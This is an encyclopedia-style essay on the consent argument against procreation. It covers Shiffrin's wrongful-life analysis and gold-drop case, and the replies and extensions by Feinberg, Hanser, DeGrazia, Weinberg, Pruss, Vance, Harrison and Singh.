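# The consent argument against procreation

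## Wrongful life suits and the rescuer who breaks an arm

The consent argument against procreation is an argument in moral philosophy about whether people may create new people. It starts from two facts: every life contains serious harms, and nobody can agree in advance to their own creation. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out its main parts in 1999, in an article on lawsuits called *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*. Its premises are these:

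1. Everyone who comes into existence suffers serious harms, death among them.
2. People who create a child impose those harms on the child.
3. The child did not consent, and could not have.
4. Imposing serious harm on someone without their consent is pro tanto wrong, unless it spares them a greater harm.
5. Creating someone spares them no greater harm, because nobody would have suffered by never existing.

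It follows that procreation is pro tanto wrong, or wrong in one respect, though other considerations may make it permissible overall. Antinatalism is the stronger view that it is always or almost always wrong to create new people, or new sentient beings generally. To reach it from the five premises, one has to add that no other consideration is weighty enough to make procreation permissible. Shiffrin did not add this. She held an "equivocal" view, on which all procreation is morally problematic but nobody has shown it to be wrong overall. Gerald Harrison and Asheel Singh argued for antinatalism in 2012.

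A better-known argument for antinatalism does not rely on consent. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar argued that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. He concluded that never existing has an advantage over existing and no drawback, so coming into existence is always a harm, however little pain the life contains. David DeGrazia replied in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?* (2010) that merely possible people have no interests, so the absence of pain is not good for those who never exist, just as the absence of pleasure is not bad for them. This reply does not refute the consent argument, whose defenders need not rank nonexistence above existence and can grant that most lives are well worth having.

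### The child who sues

Suppose a boy has a painful, debilitating and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. His life is still worth living. He brings a wrongful life suit, in which a child claims damages for burdens that come from having been created. He might sue his parents, or a doctor who failed to warn them.

American courts have mostly rejected such children's claims. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), the Supreme Court of California noted that most courts elsewhere let the parents sue in these circumstances, but none had let the child sue. A California appeal court had allowed a child damages for pain and suffering in 1980. In *Turpin* the state's supreme court also recognised the child's action, on narrower terms, and the highest courts of Washington and New Jersey followed. In *Walker by Pizano v. Mart* (1990), the Supreme Court of Arizona found that at least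 twenty states had considered wrongful life claims and only those three had accepted them, with limited damages. The number was still three when Shiffrin wrote, and *What's Unconstitutional About Wrongful Life Claims?* (2020), an article in *Defense Counsel Journal*, gives the same number.

One reason to resist the boy's claim is philosophical. He cannot complain that his parents made him worse off than he was before, because he did not exist before. Nor can he complain that they made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, because he would otherwise not have existed, and nonexistence is not a condition anyone can be in. If his parents had waited a few months, a different sperm would have fertilized a different egg, and their healthy child would have been someone else. The nonidentity problem, which Derek Parfit named, is the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have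 existed without it. In *Creating Human Beings*, DeGrazia and Joseph Millum call such choices "identity-determining" and argue that in at least some of them the parents do nothing wrong.

The same reasoning would excuse many acts that most people consider wrong. Matthew Hanser (2009), in *Harming and Procreating*, retells a case of Parfit's in which a government buries radioactive waste where it knows earthquakes will occur. Three centuries later, a leak kills thousands. The policy also raised living standards, which changed who met whom and when they conceived, so none of the dead would have existed under a safer policy. Hanser separates whether someone suffers a harm from whether an agent is answerable for it. The victims clearly suffer a harm, since they would have lived longer without the leak, and the people who buried the waste are answerable for the leak. So the fact that a person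 owes their existence to a choice does not by itself excuse whoever made it.

### Feinberg's defence and Shiffrin's answer

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defended the parents and doctors with an analogy. A rescuer has to break a drowning person's arm to pull them from the water. It would be absurd for the rescued person to sue. On Feinberg's view, the broken arm was not really a harm, because the rescue outweighed it, and a child whose life is worth living is in the same position toward his creators as the rescued person is toward the rescuer.

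Shiffrin agrees that the rescuer owes nothing, but for a different reason. She thinks the broken arm is still a harm, because it hurts and will be useless for weeks whatever else the rescuer achieved, so the rescuer needs a justification for breaking it. Feinberg thinks the overall benefit justifies the injury, while Shiffrin thinks it is justified because it averted a greater harm. Saving someone from drowning does both, so we cannot tell from this case which of the two justifies the injury.

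Other cases distinguish preventing a greater harm from providing a benefit. A lecture handout on her article, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, gives two examples involving burns. I may burn your arm without your consent if that is the only way to keep your face from burning. It is much less clear that I may burn your arm to make your face staggeringly attractive, even if the benefit to you would far outweigh the burn. In Hanser's example, one may break someone's arm to save their life but not to help them win the lottery. If overall gain were enough to justify the injury, it would be as easy to justify in the lottery case as in the drowning case.

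Shiffrin calls a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm a pure benefit. Stopping someone from falling down a manhole prevents a harm, whereas a lottery win is a pure benefit to a person who is already comfortable. Existence is also a pure benefit, because nobody was in a worse condition beforehand for the parents to relieve. Shiffrin adds that the reason for conferring a pure benefit is weak when nobody will be badly off without it, and nobody is badly off for never having been conceived. The creator therefore seems more like the donor in Shiffrin's best-known case, who drops gold from a plane and injures a stranger, than like Feinberg's rescuer.

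Shiffrin argued here that whoever harms someone for the sake of a greater pure benefit owes them compensation, while the rescuer does not. As Hanser points out, she did not strictly argue that causing such harm is impermissible. Premise 4 of the consent argument goes further, because it concerns whether creators act wrongly, not just what they owe.

### Two ways of measuring harm

Feinberg's defence depends on a comparative account of harm, on which an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they were before or than they would otherwise have been. One of Shiffrin's two complaints about such accounts is that the second comparison alone does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them, which seems far less serious. Someone who misses out on a gift is worse off than they would otherwise have been, just as someone with a broken arm is.

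She illustrates her other complaint with an example in which A's well-being falls from some level x+2 to x+1, while B's rises from x−4 to x−3. Each changes by one unit, and B ends up four units below A. On a comparative account, only A has been harmed, and B has benefited. Most people think that it matters more to avoid harming someone than to benefit them. If harm is just a decline in well-being, that priority applies to A's small loss, and it is hard to see why a loss should matter so much more than a gain when the loser is still much better off.

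One could try to keep a single scale and build the priority into its shape, as the MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes. The scale has its zero at the status quo, and each further unit of benefit or harm counts for a little less than the one before. The resulting curve is S-shaped and steeper on the harm side, so a loss outweighs an equal gain. But A's loss still counts as a harm and B's poor position does not. The handout acknowledges this, but raises the possibility that it is simply a fact about human psychology rather than an objection.

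Shiffrin instead proposes a noncomparative account, on which some conditions are harms whatever the alternative was. Her list includes broken limbs, disabilities, episodes of pain, significant losses and death. She thinks they all involve "a significant chasm or conflict between one's will and one's experience", or between one's will and one's life or circumstances more broadly. A person in pain, for example, is undergoing something they cannot will away. On this account the boy's condition is a harm to him, even though he has always had it and could not have existed without it.

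Many philosophers think that noncomparative accounts of harm fail. Gardner (2014) agrees and names Hanser, Judith Thomson and Ben Bradley among them, but she argues that harm can still figure in a solution to the nonidentity problem. Bradley listed tests for any theory of harm, including that it should fit the clear cases and allow for victims other than healthy adult humans. Michael Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, accepts most of that list and finds that Shiffrin's account does badly. Mice probably have no wills, yet people can harm them. If I break your arm while you are unconscious and restore it before you wake, I have harmed you without crossing your will. A parent who orders a child out of the mud crosses the child's will without harming the child.

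Rabenberg thinks that widening the account to cover any bad condition does not fix it. If a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence, the genius has been harmed but is not in a bad condition. And if a sorcerer replaces your severed arm with a mediocre one that aches when you raise it, he has caused you to be in a bad condition without harming you.

None of this restores Feinberg's position. Bradley thinks the counterfactual version of the comparative account is the most promising theory of harm available but still hopelessly flawed, and he concludes that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* compares that version with its main rival, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, and concludes that probably neither is true.

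Shiffrin replies that her argument does not depend on her theory of harm. It needs only the asymmetry that inflicting something like pain on a person requires a kind of justification that giving them a good does not provide. This seems a fair answer to the cases about mice and sorcerers. Hanser, for example, holds that a harm is the loss of a basic good such as sight, so a child born blind has lost nothing and suffered no harm. But he calls his disagreement with Shiffrin on this point "more verbal than real", since he agrees that the blindness is bad for the child, and her argument can rely on that agreement.

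It is a poorer answer to Hanser's other objection, which concerns the link between the parents and the bad condition. A doctor operates on a patient with 20/250 vision and improves it to 20/200. The patient still sees badly, and would not have had exactly 20/200 vision without the operation. But the doctor has not harmed him at all, not even in a way that the benefit justifies. Whether the doctor harmed him depends on how well he would have seen otherwise, and there is no such fact about a child who would otherwise not have existed. A defender of Shiffrin might say that the child would at least have been free of bad eyesight. Hanser answers that one could as easily say the child would have had no eyesight at all, and credit the parents with giving him some. Nonexistence does not belong at either end of the scale. Hanser argues the same about pain, where the scale runs from painless consciousness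 to agony and someone who never exists is nowhere on it.

The asymmetry between harms and benefits does not answer this objection, because it concerns what can justify inflicting a harm, and Hanser doubts that the parents have inflicted one. But his argument has a gap. The operation shows that the comparison matters when one can be made, but not that a person has no complaint when none can be made. Hanser supports that further claim mainly by arguing that a special rule for nonexistence would be ad hoc.

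### Imposing harm and exposing to it

DeGrazia also challenges the second premise, but on different grounds. According to Leslie Francis in *Creation Ethics and the harms of existence*, DeGrazia's book *Creation Ethics* (2012) argues that parents in favourable circumstances do not impose harm on a child, but create the conditions under which the child is exposed to both harm and benefit. On this view, if the child falls and breaks his leg at nine, his parents did not impose that harm by conceiving him.

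Shiffrin's 1999 article already contains a partial answer. Someone who puts another person in the path of an avalanche does not do the crushing, but can hardly defend themselves by saying that they only exposed the victim to it. She holds that whoever directly causes a person to be in a situation that "intrinsically delivers harm" thereby harms that person. If "harms" seems the wrong word, it is enough for her that they are responsible for the harm the person suffers.

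The example shows that exposing can be as bad as imposing when the harm is certain. It helps less with Hanser's problem, because the avalanche victim was somewhere safe beforehand and the child was not. Hanser gives a closer parallel in his notes. A doctor wakes a patient from an otherwise permanent coma, knowing that he will be in mild pain for the rest of his life. If the waking procedure causes the pain, Hanser thinks that the doctor harms the patient, though justifiably. If the pain comes from a condition the patient already had, Hanser is inclined to say that the doctor does not harm him. Procreation resembles the second version because parents usually do nothing to produce the particular pains their child will have. But the patient had his condition before the doctor acted, whereas the child had no body that could be ill or injured before his parents created him.

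How much the distinction between exposing and imposing protects parents depends on how certain a harm must be to count as imposed. DeGrazia concedes that procreating is strongly pro tanto wrong when parents know, or think it highly likely, that their child will have a serious harm from birth, because they then impose that harm. This supports Shiffrin's view of the boy with the congenital condition, at least if his parents knew. Ordinary children may be a similar case. In his 2010 reply to Benatar, DeGrazia wrote that the choice to bring someone into existence "guarantees that the individual will experience harms", and listed pain, disappointment and the trauma of facing one's own death. If certainty is what matters, every parent imposes those harms. He could answer that the harms of a fortunate life are milder or come later, but the distinction would then depend on severity, and death is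 a severe harm.

DeGrazia's second defence does not need the distinction. He thinks that even when parents impose harm, three things might override the objection: their liberty to procreate, the value of adding good to the world, and the benefits to the child. His example is a child whose parents know he will be blind but can offer him a reasonable prospect of a good life. If having him is permissible because of the benefits to him, then a pure benefit can sometimes justify a harm that nobody consented to, and premise 4 is too strict.

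## Shiffrin's case of the gold dropped from a plane

In Shiffrin's gold case, a rich man called Wealthy lives on an island and wants a project, perhaps out of boredom or kindness. His neighbours on the next island have plenty already, but would benefit from more. Old tensions between the two governments keep him from visiting, and he cannot send a message. So he makes a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, flies over the island and drops them near passers-by. He takes care not to hit anyone, though he knows that he might. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky.

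Unlucky admits that he is better off overall with the gold. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy still owes him an apology and compensation for the arm. Unlike the drowning person, whose rescuer owes nothing, Unlucky was in no trouble and would have been all right without the gold.

On the stronger reading of this verdict, Wealthy should not have dropped the gold at all, because he endangered people who had not agreed to it and was not protecting them from anything worse. On the weaker reading, he acted wrongly only if he was not prepared to take responsibility for injuries, so a donor who will pay for the surgery may go ahead. Rivka Weinberg (2015), in *The Risk of a Lifetime*, takes Shiffrin to mean that Wealthy had no right to impose the risk. An argument for antinatalism needs the stronger reading, but a wrongful life suit needs only the weaker one, since a court can make someone pay for an injury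 without finding that he should not have acted at all.

Shiffrin thinks a larger gift would not cancel Unlucky's claim to compensation. Unlucky was already better off with $5 million, so if that were enough to cancel his claim, he would never have had one. She also denies that Wealthy can build the compensation into the gift, for instance by making every cube a little heavier to cover possible injuries. The uninjured islanders would get the heavier cubes too, so Unlucky would still have received nothing for his broken arm. Wealthy would also still have decided by himself what another man's arm is worth.

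Unlucky might have taken the same risk willingly. Shiffrin accepts that a person may reasonably choose to suffer a harm for a benefit even when nobody else may inflict that harm on them for the same benefit. She understands harm as a conflict between someone's life and their will, and choosing the harm can reduce or remove that conflict. A skier who breaks her arm has the same fracture as Unlucky, but hers came from something she had set out to do, while he merely has to endure his. Someone who rejects this account of harm can still accept a simpler explanation. People differ in how much pain they would accept for money, and only a person who chooses for herself can be sure that the choice reflects how she weighs the two.

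### Whether Unlucky would have agreed

Wealthy could not ask the islanders, but he might say that they would have agreed. This appeals to hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give if asked. Rescuers rely on it when they pull an unconscious swimmer out of the water. Shiffrin thinks that when we know nothing in particular about what a person wants, we presume consent to an injury that prevents a greater harm, but refusal of one that only brings a greater benefit. She doubts that Unlucky would clearly have agreed, and she finds it unclear whether the test should be that he certainly would have agreed, that he probably would have, or that reason required him to.

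Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, distinguishes between consent inferred from a particular person's aims and consent inferred from goods that everyone ought to want. If Wealthy knew his neighbours well enough to be nearly certain that they would take the risk, the drop might be easier to defend, or he might owe less for it. Parents cannot know this about their child, because a child who does not exist has no preferences. They can guess from their own genes and circumstances, but siblings often want very different things.

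The remaining goods are those that everyone ought to want. Shiffrin seems to allow for some of these, since she accepts the appeal to hypothetical consent in a rescue, where something of "great objective significance" is at stake. But the rescue protects someone's survival, whereas procreation doesn't save anyone's life.

Shiffrin lists four factors that make hypothetical consent a weak justification for procreation:

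- Nobody suffers a great harm if the parents do nothing.
- The child may suffer severely if they go ahead.
- The child cannot get out of the situation except at a high cost.
- The parents know nothing about the individual whose consent they are assuming.

Wealthy's act is easier to defend than procreation on the third point, because an islander who dislikes being rich can throw the gold into the sea, while nobody can give up their existence so easily. Weinberg, who disagrees with Shiffrin about consent, agrees that suicide is not an easy way out, because it is frightening and usually causes others great suffering. Many people who would rather not live carry on for the sake of those who love them.

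### From the islanders to children

The burdens Shiffrin has in mind are part of ordinary lives. Once created, children have to become moral agents, face wrenching moral questions and carry out taxing duties. They go through a fair amount of pain, disappointment and loss, and then the fear and harm of death. Procreation looks worse than the gold drop in one respect, because Wealthy injured one person among many, whereas nearly everyone who lives long enough bears these burdens, and everyone dies. Life is also an easier benefit to withhold than gold, because nobody misses out on life if no one is created, while an islander who got no gold might envy a neighbour who did.

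One could object that the benefit in Shiffrin's case is too minor to compare with life. Weinberg notes that the islanders gain little from the money, which may disrupt their lives, while the injury is bodily. Shiffrin's point about larger gifts does not fully answer this objection, because it concerns what Wealthy owes afterwards. An enormous benefit might make the drop permissible even if he still owed compensation for the broken arm.

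Another difference is that the islanders existed before Wealthy took off. Chad Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, describes a case that helps us judge how much this matters. In a world where everyone dies suddenly at 40, a man called Barry makes a contagious virus in his garage that edits human genes and adds 80 years to the average life. The virus is deteriorating, he may not be able to make it again, and he has no time to ask anyone, so he drives to the nearest airport and releases it.

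Vance suspects that some readers will already object, and he adds that Barry knew about the side effects. A quarter of the world's people, about two billion, will suffer something horrific. Some will get multiple sclerosis or disabling chronic pain, and others will become suicidal, or become murderers or rapists. Everyone who reaches the new life expectancy will also go through old age. Most of the two billion may still be better off overall, but Vance thinks Barry acted wrongly by imposing such a risk on them.

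Vance argues that parents do much the same. They give a child about 80 years of life, with at least a one-in-four chance of something horrific. The fact that Barry's victims already exist only strengthens the case against parents, in his view, because Barry can at least say that he saved people from dying at 40. Parents save nobody from anything and can offer only a pure benefit. (Vance illustrates the difference with a version of the gold case in which the bars fall on impoverished children. That spoils the contrast, because gold would relieve their poverty and so would not be a pure benefit.)

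The one-in-four figure is less reliable than it looks. Vance adds up American rates for twelve misfortunes and crimes, gets 81.2%, and lowers this to 25% because many people will fall into several categories. About 20 of the 81 percentage points come from things the child might do to others. The largest item, at 29%, is severe violence by a partner, a survey category that ranges from hair-pulling to attacks with a knife or gun. If all of that counts as horrific, 25% is too low, but if none of it does, the remaining harms to the child add up to about 32% before allowing for overlap, and 25% is no longer the "very conservative" estimate he takes it to be. His argument would still work with a lower figure, but he would then have to say how much risk is too much.

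Vance is right that parents lack Barry's excuse. But Barry also enters people's bodies and rewrites their genes, and one could condemn him for that alone. He makes healthy people ill, too, and children can't make that complaint about their parents because they had no earlier health to ruin. The gold case has the same weakness, since Unlucky had a sound arm until the cube hit it.

### Violating the rights of people who do not exist yet

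Some philosophers doubt that procreation could violate anyone's rights, because the child does not exist when the parents act. Shiffrin responds with an example in which someone hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to go off in seven years, and nobody can defuse it or change its timer. The children it will kill do not exist yet, so they have no rights yet. The bomber still violates their right to life, because he has started a chain of events that will violate that right once they have it. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, gives a similar example about autonomy. Someone builds a robot that lies dormant for 25 years, then picks a 20-year-old at random and forces cosmetic surgery on them. Building the robot violates the autonomy of a person who is not yet alive.

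These cases show that an act can violate a right that does not yet exist when the act is performed. But the children in the kindergarten would have existed without the bomb and could have lived with their rights intact. Parents cannot create a child without violating the child's right not to be created without consent. They can avoid violating that right only by not creating the child, in which case nobody ever has the right.

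This does not show that there is no such right, because the same could be said of a child whose life would contain so much suffering that it was not worth living, and Vance expects everyone to agree that creating her on purpose would be wrong. So it can make sense to object to one's own creation. But this child's objection is about her misery, and would be just as strong if consent did not matter. The bomb case does not settle whether the lack of consent gives a person with a good life any objection to having been created.

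### Whether children have a right to consent

Weinberg agrees with Shiffrin that the complaint belongs to real children and not to merely possible ones, but she denies that they have a right to give or refuse consent. Only people competent to make their own decisions have that right, and babies are not competent. Adults have to decide for them, and this includes taking risks for the sake of pure benefits. For example, parents teach their children to ride bicycles, knowing that they will fall off. The islanders, by contrast, are competent adults, so Wealthy may not decide for them even for their own good.

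The obvious difficulty is that children grow up and have to live with the decision as adults. Weinberg replies that when someone's incompetence is temporary, we should leave them the decisions that can wait. We should not sell a friend's car while she is under anaesthetic, but we might sell it if she is in drug rehabilitation, is not competent to decide, and needs the money for her care. The decision about whether a child will be born cannot wait until the child is old enough to make it.

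Pruss reaches a similar view by considering proxy consent, which parents give when a child needs medical treatment. He argues that their authority cannot be limited to choices that affect only childhood. Suppose a couple learn that any child of theirs would die painlessly at four, after an ordinary early life. If parents could consent only for the years before a child is competent to decide, this couple would be allowed to have a child and a healthy couple would not, which he finds absurd.

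Pruss points out that parents could sign one form allowing emergency amputations for all their present and future children. This counts against an antinatalist who answers that nobody can consent on behalf of someone who does not exist. If we accept from Shiffrin's bomb case that an act today can violate a future child's rights, it is hard to see why an act today could not also give consent for that child.

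His main medical example is less helpful to parents. He says parents may approve the amputation of a child's gangrenous leg even if the child is unconscious and would otherwise die painlessly. But Shiffrin counts even a painless death as a harm. The amputation therefore prevents a greater harm, as the rescue did, so the example is not evidence about what parents may consent to for a pure benefit.

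Singh replies to Weinberg more directly that imposing serious harm requires an adequate justification, whether or not the person harmed can consent. This seems right, since it would be wrong to break a baby's arm even though babies have no right to refuse. Consent can justify harming someone, so anyone who harms a person unable to give it has one fewer possible justification. The consent argument therefore needs only the claim that parents cannot use consent as a defence, not the claim that procreation violates a right to consent, though Shiffrin sometimes puts the argument in those terms. Singh himself says that the harm is ultimately what counts against procreation.

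Weinberg does offer a justification, however. She thinks that people acting for a child should take reasonable risks in the child's interests, lean slightly towards caution and avoid closing off future choices. They should let a thirteen-year-old walk around the block but not climb Everest. She argues that having a child passes this test because most informed and competent people regard life as a reasonable risk. She says that the first three of Shiffrin's four factors describe how risky life is without showing that the risk is irrational. Her reply to the fourth is that parents may rely on a general guess about what their child would want, because most people love life. This answers Shiffrin only if parents may choose for their child as freely as people choose for themselves, since Shiffrin thinks that a risk can be reasonable to accept and still wrong to impose. The dispute is then about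 how much harm parents' authority allows them to impose.

Vance thinks parental authority covers only minor harms, such as making a child eat vegetables or do homework. DeGrazia had compared procreation to letting children join the Scouts, play team sports or ride in cars, all of which expose them to harm. Vance replies that no parent could send a daughter to the Girl Scouts knowing that one scout in eight would be raped and one in twelve would develop disabling chronic pain. But keeping a daughter out of such a troop makes her childhood safer, whereas deciding not to conceive makes nobody safer. The comparison therefore shows that parental authority has limits, but not that procreation exceeds them.

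Weinberg has reservations about her own answer. She grants that not playing is the more cautious choice in "a high-stakes game that need not be played", and that Shiffrin's argument would have far more force if people gave birth to competent adults. Other defenders of the consent argument are less willing to let parents decide. In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) argues that the replies from paternalism and hypothetical consent are weaker than they first appear, and that the consent argument remains a serious challenge to procreation.

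### The equivocal view

Shiffrin herself draws a more modest conclusion, that it is wrong to procreate without a commitment to share or relieve whatever burdens the child has to bear. She does not think that life's burdens make procreation wrong in itself. Her conclusion applies the weaker reading of the gold case to parents, who may have a child if they take responsibility for what follows.

People often say that parents must support their children because children are needy or because the parents chose the role. Shiffrin adds that parents owe support because they imposed the burdens of life on someone who had not agreed to them. This gives a reason to demand child support even from a father who never wanted a child, just as Wealthy owes Unlucky for his broken arm even though Wealthy tried not to hit him. If the child's burdens are unusually heavy, the same reasoning supports a claim for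 damages in a wrongful life suit.

Shiffrin writes that imposing burdens without consent may be "morally problematic but not always impermissible", and that procreation may be "a special case". Singh objects that she gives no reason for treating it as special. He suggests she may have feared that readers would reject her whole argument for wider liability if it led to antinatalism. He also doubts that compensation can do what she needs, because paying for a harm later does not make causing it permissible.

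That objection would be decisive against parents who thought of their responsibilities only afterwards. But Shiffrin asks parents to commit to those responsibilities when they act, which can affect whether the act is permissible. A builder who blasts rock near a village after arranging to repair any damage treats the villagers better than one who plans to leave town. However, the builder can mend a cracked wall, while parents cannot undo some of the burdens on Shiffrin's list, such as the child's eventual death, even if they pay for treatment and care for the child through illness.

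## Harrison's unauthorised bet and Singh's principle of permissible harm

Harrison and Singh drew the antinatalist conclusion that Shiffrin had avoided, in articles in the same 2012 issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. Singh built on Shiffrin's account of when we may harm people. Harrison argued differently in *Antinatalism, Asymmetry, and an Ethic of Prima Facie Duties*, which is mostly about suffering and whom we wrong if we create it, with a shorter part on consent.

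### Duties and victims

Harrison begins with a pair of common judgements. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create a child whose life would be happy. To explain this, he uses the British philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which settles what to do unless another duty outweighs it. His argument runs as follows:

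1. We have a duty to do something only if failing to do it would wrong someone who exists, has existed or will exist.
2. If a couple create a child who suffers, they wrong that child. So they have a prima facie duty not to create the suffering.
3. If they do not create a happy child, nobody misses out. So they have no duty to create the pleasures.
4. Only another duty can outweigh a duty.
5. Every life contains some suffering, so the duty not to create it applies to every possible child, and the pleasures of the child's life cannot outweigh it.

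Suppose an act would cause someone 10 units of suffering and is the only way to give them 1,000 units of pleasure. If the person already exists, the act may be right, because our duty to promote their pleasure outweighs our duty to prevent their suffering in this case. If the same figures describe the life of a possible child, nobody has a duty to create the 1,000 units of pleasure, but the duty not to create the 10 units of suffering remains. No duty to the child opposes it, so it would rule out having the child even if they would suffer only one unit.

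Harrison considers several duties that seem to have no victim. It seems wrong to destroy all the vegetation on a remote island, even if this harms nobody. It can seem wrong to refuse to forgive someone who has no right to forgiveness. There may also be a duty to bring about good states of affairs, whether or not anyone would miss them. Harrison answers that the person seeking forgiveness may be entitled to it, and that someone who destroys the island's vegetation lets himself down. The second answer is risky for him because, if people can be their own victims in this way, a couple who could easily have had a very happy child may have let themselves down too.

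Harrison rejects a duty to bring about good states of affairs because it would imply a duty to create happy people. But the judgement that we have no duty to create happy people is what he set out to explain, and here he uses it to support the first step of his explanation. He admits that his replies are not decisive and retreats to the weaker claim that the lack of a victim is strong evidence against a duty, especially for duties concerning pleasure and suffering. This is enough for his argument about the child's own pleasures, though it leaves room for other duties without victims.

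In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar asks why a duty should need a victim when someone breaks it, rather than a beneficiary when someone fulfils it. Requiring a beneficiary would reverse Harrison's results, because creating a happy child benefits someone, while not creating a miserable one benefits nobody who ever exists. Benatar suggests that his own asymmetry between absent pain and absent pleasure may explain why victims matter, in which case Harrison has extended Benatar's argument rather than offered an alternative. Harrison could reply that breaking a duty gives someone a complaint. If I break a promise to you, you can complain, but if I don't buy a stranger lunch, he can't, even though he would have benefited. This explains the need for a victim without any view about whether absent pain is good.

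The second step raises the earlier question about imposing harm and exposing people to it. In *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been* (2012), Metz asks whether the duty to prevent suffering is really a duty not to impose harm. Such a duty would allow parents to expose a child to unforeseeable harms that other people inflict, but every parent can foresee that their child will feel pain and die.

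The fourth step is harder to defend. Suppose I can save a stranger's life only by losing both my legs. Most people think that I may refuse, but also that I may go ahead. So the loss of my legs is bad enough to release me from the duty to rescue him, yet I have no overriding duty to keep them, or the rescue would be wrong. If the prospect of losing my legs can permit me to refuse without requiring me to, perhaps a child's happiness can likewise permit people to have the child without requiring them to. That would explain why people may have happy children but don't have to, and why it is wrong to have miserable ones. Harrison has to reject the common judgement that having a happy child is permissible.

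He doesn't share that judgement, and he gives a reason to distrust it. Evolution would have favoured people who saw nothing wrong with having children, whether or not they were right, and people have strong feelings on the subject. But this does not affect the rescue example, which has nothing to do with children. A better reply would be that I only fail to help the stranger, while parents cause suffering. Harrison would then need to show that a benefit cannot make it permissible to cause harm unless there is a duty to provide that benefit, and his theory of duties assumes this without arguing for it.

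### The winning horse

Harrison's other duty is to avoid doing anything that will seriously affect someone without their prior consent. We break it when we push someone out of the way of a truck or make a child go to school, but in those cases another duty outweighs it. He thinks no duty to the child outweighs it when parents procreate, because nobody owes a possible child a life.

This duty covers more than Shiffrin's argument, because it concerns serious effects, whether or not they are harms. Wealthy's uninjured neighbours could complain about their gold if $5 million seriously affected their lives. Even a child who never suffered could complain of having been created. Few people would take that complaint seriously, so the duty probably has little weight without the harms of life.

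Many people are glad to be alive and grateful to their parents, so it may seem odd to claim that their parents wronged them. Harrison replies with the case of a hacker who breaks into someone's bank account and bets the money on a horse. The horse wins, making the owner considerably richer. Harrison says he would be pleased and grateful if this happened to him, and might think it inappropriate to complain, but that the hacker would still have wronged him. A lie or a broken promise can also benefit the person it wrongs.

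The case shows that we can wrong people even when they are glad of what we did. It also isolates consent better than the gold case, because the hacker injures nobody. But the owner had money, and the right to decide what to do with it, before the hacker broke in, whereas a child has nothing before conception that the parents could gamble with. A closer comparison would be a guardian who invests a toddler's inheritance. Although the toddler cannot consent, the guardian does not wrong her by investing the money sensibly. He would wrong her by betting it all on a horse. Pruss, who thinks that parents can consent for their future children, could say that parents resemble the sensible guardian. An antinatalist would have to show that creating a life is more like betting on the horse.

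### Relatives, promises and parents' freedom

Harrison accepts that duties to third parties can sometimes make it right to have a child. For example, a relative might suffer terribly without a bone marrow transplant that only a new child could provide. He expects such cases to be rare, because most people think the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it. The parents' happiness, a playmate for an existing child and the continuation of the family line would not be enough. A promise to have children would not be enough either, though the philosopher Saul Smilansky had suggested that it might count in favour of having them. If John has promised Jane that he will hack into Tom's account and bet all of Tom's savings on a horse, the promise does little to excuse him.

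One of Harrison's footnotes may make this exception wider than he thinks. He writes that it would be absurd to think it worse to create a life with 20 units of suffering and 100 of pleasure than one with 10 of each. In his view, pleasure cannot outweigh the duty not to create suffering, but it can make the suffering less bad and so weaken the duty. If 1,000 units of pleasure weaken the duty a great deal, even a modest duty to a third party could outweigh it. To keep the exception narrow, Harrison needs his assumption that the suffering in a life is nearly always very significant.

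DeGrazia appeals to the parents' own freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* quotes him as writing that decisions about having children shape our lives and identities, and that the importance of procreative freedom seems "too obvious to require further defense". He thinks that would-be parents must generally be able to expect that their child's basic needs will be met, but he makes exceptions for victims of injustices such as slavery. Benatar later objected to these exceptions. In *A reply to critics of Creation Ethics* (2015), DeGrazia answered that it seems unfair to prohibit such people from becoming parents, but admitted that he had not given a substantial argument for the independent weight of procreative freedom.

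Procreative freedom is a good reason for governments not to stop people from having children. It is less clear that parents can use it to justify themselves to the child. I may have a right not to be stopped from insulting my brother, but that does not give him a reason to accept the insult. The appeal to freedom also does not fit Harrison's theory, because other people's duty not to interfere with parents is not a duty of the parents to procreate. DeGrazia would do better to deny that only duties can outweigh duties and argue that having children matters enough to parents to make it permissible.

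### Singh's two versions

Singh's 2012 principle is that we may not impose serious, ongoing harm on someone without their consent, purely to benefit them, if they cannot escape the harm without great sacrifice. This is narrower than Shiffrin's verdict on the gold case, and Wealthy may not violate it, since Unlucky's arm will heal. The principle does apply to parents who create a child for the child's benefit, because the harms of life continue until death, which is itself a harm. Singh defended the principle mainly against the objection that most people endorse their own creation.

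He gave a stricter version in 2018, in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*. There, we may knowingly cause someone non-trivial harm without their consent if, and only if, we meet two conditions:

- We reasonably expect to relieve them of another harm or save them from it.
- The harm we impose is less than the harm we aim to relieve or prevent.

Wealthy and ordinary parents both fail the first condition.

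It seems permissible to injure an attacker in self-defence, but this version, taken literally, forbids it because the injury does not save the attacker from anything. It also allows a surgeon to amputate a gangrenous leg after the patient has refused the operation, which seems wrong. Singh probably means the principle to apply only to people we cannot ask, and only to harms we justify by what they do for the person harmed. But if we restrict the principle in this way, it no longer rules out justifying procreation by the interests of parents or other third parties, so antinatalism would need a further argument.

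Singh allows some trivial harms for the sake of pure benefits. In his example, a tour leader on a train sees a magnificent sunset while his passengers are asleep. He has no time to wake them one by one, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat and bunk. Passengers who complained might seem ungrateful. But if the current risked burning or scarring them, Singh doubts the leader could reasonably assume they would all agree. He suggests that even many antinatalists would accept procreation if the harms of a typical life were sufficiently trivial.

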